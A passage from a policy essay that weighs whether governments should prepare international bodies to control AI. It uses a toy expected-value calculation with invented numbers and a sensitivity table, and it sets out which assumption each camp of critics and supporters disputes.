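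Political supervision is a weaker safeguard than the paper suggests. The paper relies partly on the White House to restrain agencies, but political appointees were behind the June 2026 controls. An international body would not answer to any elected parliament, so its member governments would have to supervise it.

Courts may offer more protection in the United States. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) identifies several ways developers could challenge a licensing system, including under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. An international licence would probably need an American law to bind American companies, which they could also challenge.

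### A toy calculation

These arguments can be combined in a simple comparison that uses invented numbers. Let *w* be the chance, over the next ten years, of an event that justifies control, and *D* the extra damage if governments then have to improvise. The expected benefit of preparing is *wD*. Let *c* be the chance that preparation leads to needless control when no such event has happened, and *H* the harm that this control does. The expected cost is (1 − *w*)*cH*. Preparing is better when

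*wD* > (1 − *w*)*cH*

Suppose *w* = 0.2, *D* = 50 and *H* = 60. The expected benefit of preparing is 0.2 × 50 = 10, and the expected harm is 0.8 × 60 × *c* = 48*c*. The two are equal when *c* is 10/48, or about 0.21. Governments should therefore prepare if doing so has less than about a 21 per cent chance of causing needless control, and refuse if the chance is higher.

The table shows how the break-even value moves when one assumption changes.

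| Assumption | *w* | *D* | *H* | Break-even *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 0.21 |
| An event that justifies control is unlikely | 0.05 | 50 | 60 | 0.04 |
| Such an event is as likely as not | 0.5 | 50 | 60 | 0.83 |
| Preparation barely improves the response | 0.2 | 15 | 60 | 0.06 |
| Needless control could be permanent | 0.2 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

Unprepared governments can impose needless control too, so *c* should include only the extra chance that preparation creates. Suppose the chance of needless control is 12 per cent without preparation and 30 per cent with it. Then *c* is 0.18, and preparing is still slightly better. A critic who assumes that refusing these bodies would prevent needless control treats the 12 per cent as zero, uses 0.30 for *c*, and concludes that not preparing is better.

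### Which number each camp disputes

Kratsios, who dismisses existential risk, is disputing *w*. So is an accelerationist who thinks hardly any event could justify control. On that view, *w* is close to zero and almost any risk of needless control is too high. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents, all from leading AI conferences, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task. The survey result can't simply be used as *w*, which could be higher because smaller disasters might also justify control, or lower because AI might not outperform people at every task within ten years.

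Thierer mostly disputes *D*, because if international controls can't work, preparing them prevents no harm. Winter and Bullock think *D* is enormous, and they would spend almost any amount of public money to reduce it. The financial and medical histories suggest that improvising is harmful, but that preparation prevents only part of the harm. *D* should therefore count only the damage that preparation would prevent, which may be much less than the damage a crisis does.

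Accelerationists and Thiel emphasize *H*. The nuclear example suggests that *H* can be large, although national regulators caused that harm. *H* also depends on how long a mistake lasts, which governments can influence. Romano proposes putting end dates in crisis laws so that legislators have to reconsider them. If needless control does its 60 units of harm evenly over ten years, a law that ends after two years does only 12. The break-even value of *c* then rises above 1, so preparing would be better even if it were certain to cause needless control. But governments often renew such laws. If they kept this one for the full ten years half the time, the average harm would be 36 and the break-even value about 0.35.

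Someone with the sovereignty-first view would count international control as a loss even after a real disaster, so their calculation needs another term. If they set that loss at 20 and expect preparation to make the response international, they would subtract 0.2 × 20 = 4 from the benefit of 10, which lowers the break-even value to 0.125. They could avoid this loss by preparing at home, as Winter and Bullock mainly recommend.

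Critics and supporters disagree most about *c*, for which there is little evidence. Britain has the stronger testing institute, but it was the United States that restricted models, which suggests that testing capacity adds little to the chance of needless control. China's registry suggests the opposite. Neither case yields a percentage, so critics who put *c* above 0.21 and supporters who put it below are both relying mostly on judgement.
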